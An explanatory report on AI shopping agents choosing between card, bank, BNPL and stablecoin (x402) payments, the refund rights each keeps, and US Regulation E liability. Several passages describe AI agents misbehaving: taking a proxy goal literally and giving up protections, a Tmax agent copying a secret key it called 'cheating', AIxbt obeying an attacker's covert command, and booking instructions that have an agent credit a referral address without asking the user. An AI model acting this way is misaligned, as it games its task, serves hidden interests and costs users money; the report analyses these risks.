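# AI agents that choose how to pay, and the consumer protections lost on cheaper payment systems

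## Payment systems, their protections, and how AI agents pay

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other programs. An agent that buys something can often pay for it in more than one way. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a certain hotel room at the lowest total price. The booking site charges $400 by card or $390 in stablecoins. Stablecoins are digital tokens with a fixed target value, usually one US dollar, that move on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single bank runs. The agent follows the instruction and pays $390 in stablecoins. The traveller saves $10 but gives up the card network's procedure for recovering the money if the room turns out not to exist. Nobody told the agent about that procedure, and quite possibly the traveller never thought of it.

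Discounts of about this size exist. Zhou (2025), in *Ctrip's overseas version launches stablecoin payment, supporting USDT and USDC*, described booking a hotel in Vietnam through Trip.com with the stablecoin USDT and saving 2.35%, which would equal $9.40 on a $400 room. This was one reporter's test, and only some hotels were cheaper this way. One payment had no wallet fee, but another had a fee of 2.39 USDT, which would cancel about a quarter of the $9.40 saving.

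Card networks and stablecoin ledgers are both payment rails, which are systems that move money from payer to payee under their own rules. Those rules determine how much of the $400 the merchant keeps and what happens when something goes wrong.

### Agentic payments and autopay

An agentic payment is one that an AI agent decides on and starts within instructions given earlier, without the user approving it at that moment. Autopay also runs without such approval, but the user has settled more of the details beforehand. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (January 2026), a white paper that grew out of a symposium of banks, card networks, technology companies and consumer advocates, contrasts two instructions. "Pay my electric bill on the 15th" fixes the payee and the date, so the software only has to start the payment on that day. An instruction to find and buy the best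 laptop under $500 for a 13-year-old leaves the product and the shop open, and it may leave the means of payment open too. The association calls the user's consent to the eventual purchase "prospective and conditional".

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) uses a broader definition, which depends less on how sophisticated the software is than on whether it can start a transaction under delegated authority. A simple script that controls a wallet may therefore count as an agent. The association's definition excludes such scripts. It is more useful for examining how agents choose a payment system, since a fixed script pays the same way every time.

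### Cards

If the agent pays the $400 by card, the booking site sends the card details to its own bank, the acquirer, which passes them over the Visa or Mastercard network to the issuer, the bank that gave the traveller the card. The issuer checks the account, looks for signs of fraud and approves or declines the payment within seconds. At approval, the issuer has only promised to pay. The money moves in a batch, often a day or more later, from the issuer to the acquirer to the booking site. A debit card payment comes out of the traveller's bank account, while a credit card issuer lends the traveller the money until the bill arrives.

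The merchant pays for all this. The largest charge is interchange, which Dautner (2026), in *Visa, Mastercard fend off fee foes*, describes as a fee the merchant's bank pays to the issuer, commonly a percentage of the sale plus a fixed amount. The rate depends on the type of card, the kind of merchant and whether the sale happens online. For Visa and Mastercard in the United States it averaged 2.36% in 2025, or $9.44 on the $400 hotel room, according to merchants' coalition figures in BNN Bloomberg's *Visa, Mastercard US$38 billion swipe fee settlement wins U.S. judge’s approval* (2026). The merchant also pays network and processor charges. Reppel, Caspers and colleagues (2025), in *x402*, a white paper by the makers of a rival system, put the typical total at 2.9% plus 30 cents, or $11.90 here, which leaves the merchant with $388.10.

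The merchant can offer the ten-dollar discount because receiving $390 in stablecoins leaves it $1.90 better off than receiving $400 by card, before the cost of handling the tokens. That cost may be $1.90 or more. Venable's *Stablecoins* (2026), a law firm's note to merchants, warns that custody, compliance software and processors' markups can offset part of the saving.

The card fee helps pay for chargebacks. A chargeback reverses a card payment through the network's dispute process, taking the money back from the merchant's side. Suppose the traveller arrives and the hotel has no record of the booking. The traveller writes to the booking site, gets no answer and calls the issuer. The issuer assigns the complaint to one of the network's categories, such as fraud, service not provided, service not as described or charged twice. It usually credits the $400 to the traveller provisionally and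 sends the claim over the network to the acquirer, which debits the merchant, typically adding a dispute fee.

The merchant can accept the claim or contest it by sending evidence, such as a confirmation from the hotel or proof that the guest stayed. If the issuer finds the evidence convincing, it puts the $400 back on the traveller's bill. Otherwise, the claim goes to another round, and if the two banks still disagree, the network decides and charges the loser. A card payment can be reversed for up to 120 days, according to Reppel and colleagues.

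The traveller never has to track down the merchant or sue anyone. Even if the booking site has gone bankrupt, the claim can succeed, because the acquirer takes the loss. This is why acquirers vet merchants carefully before signing them and often hold back part of a travel company's takings. Chargebacks protect travellers much less against their own agents than against merchants and thieves. If the agent books a real room in the wrong city and the hotel is ready to honour the booking, the traveller will usually lose the dispute.

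US law requires some of this protection, and the networks' private rules go further. The Consumer Bankers Association cites zero liability for unauthorized transactions and additional chargeback rights, and says the networks pay for them through interchange. Interchange does help fund these protections, but issuers also spend it on rewards and keep some as profit, so only part of the $9.44 pays for the traveller's protection. Merchants often build the fee into what they charge everybody, so the traveller doesn't see a separate price for protection and gets it with the room by paying by card. A stablecoin discount separates the protection from the room price by returning some of the fee to customers who leave the card system that the fee supports.

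A settlement that a US judge preliminarily approved in June 2026 may narrow the gap. Visa and Mastercard would lower interchange by 0.1 percentage point for five years, or 40 cents on this room, and cap it at 1.25% for standard consumer cards for eight years, which would make the fee $5 at most. The settlement would also give merchants more freedom to add card surcharges, so the remaining difference would appear more often in the prices an agent compares. Radar Digital's *Visa and Mastercard back US$ 38 billion settlement* reported that the two companies were still seeking court approval in mid-November.

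### Bank transfers

The booking site might also offer "pay by bank". In the United States, such payments commonly run over the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the batch system that carries payroll deposits and utility bills. The traveller authorizes a debit, the merchant's bank sends the request through the clearing house, and the traveller's bank pays. Settlement takes one to three days, according to Reppel and colleagues. Each bank knows its own customers. The merchant pays the fee, which the Consumer Bankers Association describes as much lower than a card's.

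If the traveller tells the bank that nobody authorized an ACH debit, the bank can return it to the merchant's bank, generally within 60 days under network rules. The grounds for a return are narrow. They cover a debit that the customer never agreed to or one for the wrong amount, but not a payment to a hotel that turned out to be shut. The traveller has to deal with the merchant in that case.

Instant transfers on FedNow (run by the Federal Reserve) and the RTP network (owned by a group of large banks) reach the recipient within seconds of the payer's bank sending them. The payment is then final, meaning that it can't be reversed without the recipient's cooperation. The payer's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient can ignore the request. Banks pay a few cents for each transfer. Finality is separate from speed, since a card payment takes days to reach the merchant and can be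 reversed for months.

### Buy now, pay later

With buy now, pay later (BNPL), a lender checks the traveller's identity, often runs a light credit check, pays the merchant the $400 minus a fee, and collects from the traveller, typically in four instalments over six weeks. As with cards, the merchant bears the main cost. The traveller pays nothing extra on an interest-free plan if the instalments arrive on time, but may owe late fees if they don't.

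When the room doesn't exist, the traveller complains to the lender, and the outcome depends a good deal on the lender's own policy. Some lenders pause the instalments while they investigate. A traveller who has paid only $100 is in a better position than one who has paid $400 and wants it back. A card may also be involved, because some lenders pay the merchant with a single-use card number and many customers repay by debit card. More than one dispute process could then apply, and a customer, or an agent reading a checkout page, can't easily tell which one does.

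### Stablecoins through x402

The discount price in the hotel example uses a newer system called x402. This open protocol lets software pay for a web resource, usually in stablecoins, when a server responds with "402 Payment Required", a status code that was in the web's standards for decades but almost never used. The crypto exchange Coinbase developed x402 and later handed it to a foundation, which launched under the Linux Foundation in April 2026. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, stresses that x402 is a negotiation protocol and that other systems move the money.

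In the flow that Coinbase documents, the agent requests the room from the booking server, which responds with a payment request listing the price, the address to pay and the options it accepts. The agent picks an option and resends its request with a signed payment authorization. The server passes the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks payments and submits them to the blockchain. Once the facilitator confirms that the authorization is valid, the server makes the booking, has the facilitator settle the payment, and returns the confirmation to the agent. The signature covers the amount, the recipient, the network and an expiry time, so no intermediary can change $390 to $900, but it doesn't guarantee that the guest will get a room. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists this gap between payment and service among the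 main open problems.

Settlement takes about a second. The facilitator charges a tenth of a cent per transaction after the first thousand each month, including the blockchain's fee. Once settled, a payment is irreversible under the two ordinary payment schemes, one for a fixed price and one for a price up to a ceiling. Coinbase says the arrangement protects sellers and "puts the burden on buyers to choose who they pay". A seller can issue a refund by sending a new transfer, but no bank or network can require it.

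In June 2026 the travel site Travala opened its more than 2.2 million hotels to AI agents paying in USDC through x402, at a transaction cost of about one cent per booking, according to The Block's *Travala unveils agentic AI travel protocol with gasless USDC payments on Base* (2026). Payments still need a final signature from the user's wallet, so by the strict definition they are not quite agentic. The skills.sh instructions for agents that book through Travala, *book-hotel*, also require the agent to get the user's approval and to cap the payment at about 5% above the expected price.

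The same instructions cover at length the case where the payment settles and the hotel confirms, but the agent never receives the reply. If the agent tries again, it will pay twice. A double charge on a card is a standard ground for dispute. With the stablecoin payment, the agent must query the booking server before it retries. It must also not draft a refund request, because the server has no refund flow for completed bookings. The hotel's cancellation terms still apply, and the sample booking can be cancelled free of charge until two days before arrival. A merchant can promise refunds on any payment system, but nobody can enforce that promise for the stablecoin payment.

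That lack comes from the payment scheme, not from stablecoins themselves. *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026) proposed a way to make x402 payments refundable, and the x402 project adopted it on May 13, 2026. An escrow contract can hold the buyer's money until a designated party releases it to the seller or returns it. Coinbase's software for buyers includes a version of this scheme by default. However, the seller has to offer it, and a seller who chose x402 to avoid chargebacks has little reason to do so.

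The designers of x402 mainly had much smaller purchases in mind than hotel rooms. Reppel and colleagues write about agents that buy a market quote for two cents or a court ruling for ten. A fixed card fee of 30 cents makes such sales impossible, and hardly anyone would dispute a two-cent charge. The problem arises when a $390 payment goes through the same system and is just as final.

### What an identity check does for the payer

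Banks, card issuers and most exchanges must run "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which means establishing who a customer is before opening an account and then watching the account for signs of crime. Gong contrasts this with blockchain finance, where a program can hold a wallet and transact without opening an account. The clearest case is a self-custodied wallet, where the user or the agent holds the keys and no company has checked the owner or can stop a payment.

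Coinbase's x402 facilitator screens both payer and recipient against US sanctions lists and for signs of risk, and refuses to settle payments that fail. This screening can catch an address with a known bad history, but the traveller can't use it to find out who owns a new one. Anyone may run a facilitator, so other operators may screen differently. Checks on the payer can be even lighter. Zhou had to give Trip.com only a name and an email address to book the hotel in USDT.

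KYC makes a payee traceable, but it doesn't return a victim's money. If the traveller sends $390 to a fraudster's bank account, the police or a court can obtain the account holder's name from the bank. That may deter some fraudsters from opening accounts in their own names. However, the account may belong to someone who lent it out for a fee, and the money may have left within the hour. An instant bank transfer is final even though both parties are fully identified.

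Identity checks do more for the payer on card networks, though indirectly. The acquirer must cover a chargeback when the merchant can't, so it has a financial reason to know who the merchant is. The check supports a refund that the rules already provide for.

### The bankers' comparison of rails

The Consumer Bankers Association sets the rails side by side as follows.

| Payment rail | Settlement speed | Chargeback rights | Clarity about liability | Reversibility |
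|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks | Delayed | Yes | High | Yes |
| ACH | Delayed | Limited | Medium | Limited |
| BNPL and embedded credit | Varies | Fragmented | Medium to low | Varies |
| Stablecoins and x402 | Instant | None | Low | No |

The association represents retail banks, which issue cards and collect interchange, so a table with cards at the top suits its members. The table is also coarse. It has no row for instant bank transfers, which would have the same "instant" and "no" entries as stablecoins even though they run entirely inside the banking system. The last row predates the refundable scheme of May 2026.

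However, the companies that sell the alternative agree with the banks on the central point, that buyers cannot reverse a payment, though the two sides disagree about whether this is a selling point. Reppel and colleagues at Coinbase mark x402 as "not reversible" in their own comparison and present that as a benefit to merchants. Triple-A, which processed Zhou's payment, offers travel companies "No Chargeback" and full control of refunds in *Airlines, Hotels and Booking Platforms*. The description is probably accurate, since the two sides have opposite interests and still agree on it.

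### Who chooses the rail

In the hotel example, several other parties have already influenced the choice by the time the agent compares $400 with $390.

The traveller may have already decided how the agent pays by choosing which payment methods to give it. An agent with a card and no wallet pays by card. Zhang and colleagues describe one product for this, Mastercard Agent Pay, which lets agents pay with tokenized credentials that stand in for the real card number, while authorization and settlement stay on the card network. If the traveller funds a stablecoin wallet, the agent can pay from that instead. Coinbase's spend controls can then cap each payment and total spending, and restrict the networks, tokens and payees, but they don't control whether a payment is refundable.

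The merchant decides what to accept and at what price, but the merchant's platform often makes these decisions by default. When the e-commerce company Shopify introduced USDC payments in June 2025, merchants had to change their settings to refuse them, as Weiss (2025) reported for *Fortune*. Shopify offered merchants up to 0.5% cash back for accepting USDC and planned a reward for customers who paid with it. A cost-minimizing agent, meaning one whose stated goal is only to minimize price and fees, would treat a customer reward as a lower price.

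Wallet software further limits the agent's payment options. Under x402, the agent can choose only from options that the seller advertises and its own client has registered, so a programmer's default can remove a refundable option before any model chooses.

The Consumer Bankers Association warns that a developer could configure an agent to prefer payment systems that earn the developer referral fees or saleable data, and that the user would not know to object. Symposium participants also worried that merchants' agents might persuade shoppers' agents to give up protections in exchange for lower prices. The white paper presents both as risks and gives no examples of either happening.

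Travala already offers developers a 10% rebate, in a bitcoin-backed token, as an incentive to build agents on its protocol. The *book-hotel* instructions include a wallet address used to credit their author with a reward for each booking. Under these instructions, the agent must send the address every time and must not ask the user about it.

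## What theory predicts of an agent told to minimize cost

Suppose the agent has no hidden incentives and does exactly what the traveller asked. It compares total prices and pays the lowest. Its goal doesn't include keeping the right to dispute a charge, so it gives up that right whenever doing so saves a cent, whether the right is worth a dime or a hundred dollars to the traveller. The Consumer Bankers Association describes a similar case in insurance, where an agent that looks for the lowest premium may leave its user underinsured. Premiums are often low because they buy less cover, and a payment method can likewise be cheaper because it offers weaker recourse.

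"The lowest total price" is a proxy objective, meaning a stated goal that covers only part of what the person cares about.

### The proxy-objective result

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens when a machine pursues an incomplete goal. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once those are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The person gives the machine a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step to score higher on it.

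Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If an unmentioned attribute were still above that value, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the goal does mention, and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "may not even be suboptimal", since the person might care very little about what was lost. Their second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee the person's utility ends up below any given level. First, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is closed and bounded.) This tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute is worth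 less and less relative to the resources it uses. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough minimum value.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the goal they give it includes only two of these. Whichever two they pick, total utility rises at first, then levels off and finally falls below where it started, and the early rise makes the later losses easy to miss.

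### Which assumptions hold for payments

For the hotel booking, the relevant attributes are the money the traveller keeps and the chance of recovering what they paid if something goes wrong. The instruction covers only the money. The theory applies only if the two attributes trade off, as they do when the booking site charges less for a payment without recourse. If it charges $400 either way, the agent saves nothing by dropping the protection, so its choice might depend on a default setting in the wallet software. If the price is the same but the card pays cash back, the protected payment is the cheapest, and a cost-minimizing agent will choose it, though not because of the protection.

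The small steps in the proof don't fit payments well, because an agent can't give up a little recourse to save a few cents. It chooses among a few payment methods, and the consumer loses all protection only if the cheapest one has none.

The second theorem fits even less well, because it involves unlimited loss. The lowest possible recovery is zero, so on a single booking the traveller can lose at most the price of the room and perhaps the cost of finding another.

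One later result applies in part to payments. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that under certain conditions a fixed goal defined by outcomes becomes dangerous because the agent is competent, while an agent acting simply or at random stays safe. The paper is about catastrophes, and it acknowledges that most known cases of agents exploiting a badly specified goal have been benign. In payments, too, a more capable agent has more ways to give up protection. An agent that holds one card can't give up protection at all, while one that can search a hundred sites and set up its own wallet will find the cheap, unprotected offer much more often.

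Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the machine keep every unmentioned attribute unchanged, or that the person revise the goal at regular intervals. To keep recourse unchanged, a payment agent would choose the cheapest option that is at least as refundable as the traveller's usual one. Revising the goal works less well, because it depends on the person noticing what has changed. A traveller who has lost the right to a chargeback sees a valid booking and a saving. If 3% of bookings go wrong, there is a 74% chance that ten in a row will go smoothly and give the traveller no reason to change the instruction.

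### Why people leave protections out of their instructions

A complete instruction would avoid the traveller's problem, but people rarely write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain why in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Economists and legal scholars concluded decades ago that a contract usually can't cover every contingency, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and unverifiable terms can't be enforced. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same holds for the goals people give to AI systems, and call misspecified goals "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

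All these reasons apply to the hotel booking. The traveller may not know that refund rights differ between payment systems. A traveller who does know still won't spell out dispute procedures to book one night. And an agent can't easily check in advance whether it has followed the instruction "make sure I can get my money back", because the outcome of a dispute depends on the merchant's evidence and the bank's judgment.

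People manage with incomplete contracts because the surrounding society fills the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot gets a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A human mover whose contract doesn't cover vases either walks around it. The mover knows that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed, and so treats "don't break things" as an implied term. A human assistant told to find the lowest price would probably also hesitate before sending $390 to an unfamiliar website with no way to get it back. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems also need a way to learn what a community would condemn and to count that against an action.

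The argument that instructions are incomplete fits payments closely, but the implied term is less clear than in the vase example. Few people want their vase broken, but they may well disagree about whether a 2% saving justifies giving up a chargeback. Someone who pays in stablecoins every week might be annoyed by an agent that insisted on a card.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about jobs where only part of the work can be measured. Strong rewards for the measurable part pull effort away from the rest, which is an argument for paying teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores. An agent can measure a price exactly but can only guess how likely a refund is. So "find a good price" might serve the traveller better than "find the lowest price", although the agent would then miss some savings.

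The economists' other remedy is to "sell the firm" to the agent, so that the agent bears all the consequences of its decisions. The equivalent for software is a goal that includes those consequences.

### Putting a price on lost protection

For a payment rail *r*, a fuller objective is:

**expected cost of *r* = price + fees + *q* × (1 − *s*) × *L* + *e***

Here *q* is the chance of a problem such as fraud or non-delivery, *s* is the share of the loss that the payer recovers, *L* is the loss, and *e* is the expected cost of any legal duties attached to the payment. A cost-minimizing agent treats the last two terms as zero.

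The examples below also set *e* to zero to keep the arithmetic simple, though a company might have to screen the recipient or keep records for the authorities. As *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) puts it, "compliance does not disappear simply because payment rails change".

These numbers are invented. The room costs $400 by card, or $392 in stablecoins after a 2% discount. Something goes wrong with 3% of bookings, and the traveller then loses $400. On average, the traveller recovers 80% of that loss after paying by card and 10% after paying in stablecoins.

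| Rail | Price and fees | Expected unrecovered loss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | $400.00 | 3% × 20% × $400 = $2.40 | $402.40 |
| Stablecoin | $392.00 | 3% × 90% × $400 = $10.80 | $402.80 |

The discount saves $8.00, but the lost protection costs $8.40, so the card is better by 40 cents. The cost-minimizing agent pays in stablecoins anyway. The two payment systems break even when *q* is $8 ÷ (70% × $400), or about 2.9%.

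On these numbers the agent's mistake costs the traveller only $0.40, and small changes reverse the answer. With a $10 discount, stablecoins come out $1.60 ahead. With the $8 discount, if only 0.5% of bookings go wrong, the lost protection is worth $1.40 and the traveller should take the discount. If 10% go wrong, the agent gives up $28 of protection to save $8. The cost-minimizing agent chooses stablecoins in all these cases, but whether that is right depends on how often bookings go wrong, which it doesn't consider.

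The recovery shares can change too. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) specifies an escrow arrangement for refundable stablecoin purchases. The design was first developed around travel agencies' booking engines, ticketing deadlines and fare rules. In the example with the $8 discount, the stablecoin payment would become the better choice if its recovery share rose from 10% to just over 13%. The card's 80% recovery share is also an average over different kinds of trouble, and would be much lower if the main danger were the agent booking the wrong city.

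Now suppose the agent is buying a piece of market data for $0.05. The fixed card fee of 30 cents is six times the price. With the same *q* and recovery shares, the card's protection is worth about a tenth of a cent. The agent doesn't need to estimate *q*, because even if every purchase failed and nobody refunded anything, it would lose 5 cents each time, far less than the card fee. The cheaper payment system is clearly the right choice here, and requiring the agent to always pay by card would be a mistake. The exception is an agent that keeps buying from one seller. Ten thousand purchases come to $500, which the seller could collect in a single monthly card charge with a fee of about $14.80.

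### A user who can't afford the loss

The formula treats a 3% chance of losing $400 the same as a sure loss of $12. That is reasonable for someone who books often and can bear an occasional loss. For a traveller with $450 in the bank, losing $400 may mean missing the rent, paying late fees and borrowing at high interest.

Suppose losing the $400 would do this traveller $1,200 of harm, and that a partial refund would reduce the harm in proportion. Even if something goes wrong with only 1% of bookings, the lost protection now costs 1% × 70% × $1,200, which is again $8.40, and the card is the better choice. The break-even chance of trouble falls from 2.9% to just under 1%. For a wealthier traveller booking the same room, for whom losing $400 does only $400 of harm, the protection is worth $2.80 and the discount is a good deal. The two travellers could give the agent the same instruction at the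 same prices and still need different payment methods. The Consumer Bankers Association has a similar worry that agents that invest might cause losses "that the consumer cannot absorb".

The timing of a refund also matters to the poorer traveller, because a refund that arrives in three months can't cover this month's rent. A credit card therefore suits this traveller better than a debit card.

### Mistakes by the agent itself

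So far the loss has started from the price of the room, but an agent's own mistake can make it much larger. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that irreversible payments make such mistakes more costly. Once a blockchain network accepts a transfer, the record is permanent, and if an agent sent the money to the wrong address, "no entity has the power to undo it". They cite an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 in cryptocurrency to an attacker who had covertly given it a command.

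Suppose, again inventing the number, that one payment in a million goes as badly wrong as Lobstar Wilde's. That adds 45 cents to the expected cost of every irreversible payment, more than the 40-cent difference between the two rails in the hotel example. Keeping only $500 in the wallet would cut the 45 cents to 0.05 cents. This limit reduces *L* but not *s*, and Zhang and colleagues list no kind of spending rule for blockchain agents that deals with refunds.

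Marino and Juels contrast blockchains with traditional finance, where they say transactions can often be reversed. This is true of cards but not of instant bank transfers. They also acknowledge exceptions to irreversibility, such as the ability of some stablecoin issuers to freeze tokens. Freezing may stop a thief from spending the money, but it doesn't by itself return it, and an issuer seems unlikely to step in over one hotel room. Payment errors are only a small part of their argument, which is mostly about agents that do harm on purpose or that nobody can trace.

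### Three causes of the same choice

When an agent pays in stablecoins and the traveller loses a chargeback right, the cause may be an incomplete instruction, a developer who earns money from stablecoin payments, or a merchant who wants to avoid disputes. The payment record would look the same in each case. The Consumer Bankers Association lists agents with a single narrow goal alongside agents whose developers collect referral fees, under a heading about agents that serve interests other than the consumer's, although the two problems have different remedies.

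If the instruction was incomplete, adding a sentence about refunds should change the agent's choice. But a developer who earns a fee on each stablecoin payment has a reason to build an agent that ignores that sentence. One way to detect this is to offer the agent both payment systems repeatedly at the same price. A cost-minimizing agent has no reason to prefer either, so if it keeps choosing the one that pays its developer, that is a reason to examine the developer's contracts. It is not proof of bias, because an innocent default setting could produce the same pattern. A ban on kickbacks would address the developer's fee but would not help a traveller who forgot to mention refunds.

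A merchant's discount, by contrast, does save the traveller money up front. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK: Stablecoins in Retail Payments* that stablecoin arrangements leave it to users, intermediaries and courts to prevent errors and settle disputes. A merchant who persuades customers to switch therefore avoids the card fee and any refunds that a card network would have forced it to make.

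The second saving is largest for the least reliable merchants. With the same invented numbers, a site where 3% of bookings go wrong and customers recover 80% loses $9.60 per room to refunds. At the same recovery rate, a site where 0.5% go wrong loses $1.60. The less reliable site can therefore afford to offer customers $8 more to give up their chargeback rights. If merchants act on this, a bigger discount is a sign of a higher *q*, and an agent that treats every extra dollar off as pure gain will tend to pick the sellers most likely to fail. Merchants have a clear motive to set discounts this way, but there is no good evidence that they do. The 2.35% saving that Zhou found on Trip.com is no larger than an ordinary card fee, so the fee alone could explain it.

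### Would a capable model infer what the traveller wants?

The theorem describes an agent that takes instructions literally, and language models don't fit it exactly because they aren't pure price minimizers. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), the small model GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritize price. But a model can fail to pick the cheapest seller without understanding what the buyer wants, so these results don't show that a language model would realize that someone booking a hotel wants to be able to get the money back.

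*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how agents cope with missing instructions, though not on purchases. The study removed parts of the instructions for 48 computer tasks, or made them vague, and ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's tools and context. With full instructions, the agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and respected its constraints in 98.7%. When the constraints were missing, the agents still completed the task in 77.5% of runs, but they respected the constraints in only 4.7% and rarely asked about them. The paper estimates that answering the questions the agents did ask would have raised the share of runs that respected the constraints only to 9.4%.

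The 4.7% figure probably makes the agents look worse than they are, since even a thoughtful person couldn't have guessed some of the missing rules. The five models also didn't include the newer GPT-6 Astra, which Huang and colleagues used to polish their text. More encouragingly, compliance was about ten times as high, at 46.6%, when the instructions mentioned the constraints ambiguously, so even a vague remark about refunds might help a lot.

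To avoid testing agents on rules they couldn't guess, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, had reviewers check that an agent could discover each unstated requirement by looking around. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space, and obviously doesn't want to lose files that have no backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of 205 simulated phone tasks. On the tasks about irreversible harm, the best score was 50.0%, by Claude Opus 4.5. These scores are low because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and newer models may do better. The agents also couldn't ask the user questions. Agents commonly failed because they acted without first checking their surroundings, which in a purchase would mean paying without reading the refund terms.

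A model may also understand what the user wants and not act on it. *Tmax* (2026) describes a small agent, trained by reinforcement learning, that was supposed to break a cipher by analysis. Instead, it copied the secret key from the program's internals, called this "cheating", and submitted the answer anyway on the grounds that the task didn't prohibit it. This was one of two clear cases in a light check of a single model, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. But an agent could easily reason the same way about a payment method that the traveller hadn't ruled out.

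Better inference of the traveller's wishes would help, but the agent also needs facts that the instruction doesn't contain. In the hotel example, the right rail depended on how often bookings at that site go wrong, how much of the money each rail would return, and whether the traveller could afford to lose $400. The traveller may know only the last of these. The agent would still have to look up the seller's record, read the refund terms and ask about the traveller's finances before it could tell whether the $8 saving was worth taking.

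## What the law in force gives a consumer whose agent has paid

The law partly determines the recovery share *s* and the legal cost *e* in that calculation, and its effect differs by payment rail. In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumer bank accounts, and the Truth in Lending Act (TILA) of 1968 covers credit cards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the detailed rules, Regulation E for EFTA and Regulation Z for TILA, along with official comments on how to apply them. Congress wrote these laws with thieves and dishonest merchants in mind, before software could shop for consumers.

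### Regulation E: debit cards and bank transfers

Regulation E limits how much a traveller can lose if a thief uses their debit card. The limits appear in *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A traveller who tells the bank within two business days of learning that the card is gone loses at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. If the traveller doesn't report the theft within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, there is no limit on losses from later thefts that a prompt report would have prevented.

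An example in the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* shows how the amounts combine. Someone steals a card on Monday, and the owner finds out the same day but doesn't call the bank until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The owner is liable for $50 of the $100 and $450 of the $600, or $500 in all. If the thief had taken the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, the owner would be liable for only $150.

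Carelessness doesn't change these amounts, even if the owner wrote the PIN on the card. Card networks often go further and charge the customer nothing (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). The bank must also prove either that the consumer authorized the transfer or that the conditions for charging the consumer are met (U.S. Code, *§ 1693g. Consumer liability*).

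All of this applies only to an "unauthorized" transfer. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines this as a transfer that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer furnished with an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account. This furnished-access exception lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized.

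The official comment applies the exception to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and makes the consumer "fully liable". If a traveller lends a nephew a debit card to buy $50 of groceries and he spends $900, the traveller bears the whole $900, and the $50 and $500 limits on liability don't apply. An agent with a stored card number and a spending limit seems to be in much the same position as the nephew.

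To end this exposure, the traveller has to notify the bank. Under the rule's wording, telling the agent to stop or deleting the app isn't enough. The exception doesn't cover a thief's transfers, because the comments treat a transfer as unauthorized when someone got the card from the consumer by fraud or robbery.

Under the regulation, a transfer that benefits the consumer isn't unauthorized. If the agent goes $200 over its limit for a better room and the traveller sleeps in it, the claim fails on this ground too. The Consumer Bankers Association's white paper gets this backwards. It says that the exception doesn't apply if the consumer benefited from the transaction, which would mean that a benefit helps the consumer's claim.

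Regulation E also requires banks to investigate "errors", which include incorrect transfers. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), a law firm's note, warns that banks may have to cover agents' mistakes as errors. That seems doubtful for most mistakes. *Credit and Debit Card Issuers' Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that a double charge counts as an incorrect transfer but a complaint about the goods generally doesn't. The Consumer Bankers Association imagines an agent that buys 500 apples instead of 5. If the shop charges the right price for 500 apples, the transfer matches the order, even though the order was a mistake.

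Some banks now address agents in their terms. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reported in November that the bank had told customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. In December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting such losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). No contract can raise a consumer's liability for an unauthorized transfer above the limits in Regulation E. However, the furnished-access exception may already put most agents' transfers outside those limits, and a bank's term would add little to the consumer's liability for those transfers. The term would matter more where it is unclear whether the exception applies, such as when a stranger hijacks the agent.

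### Regulation Z: credit cards

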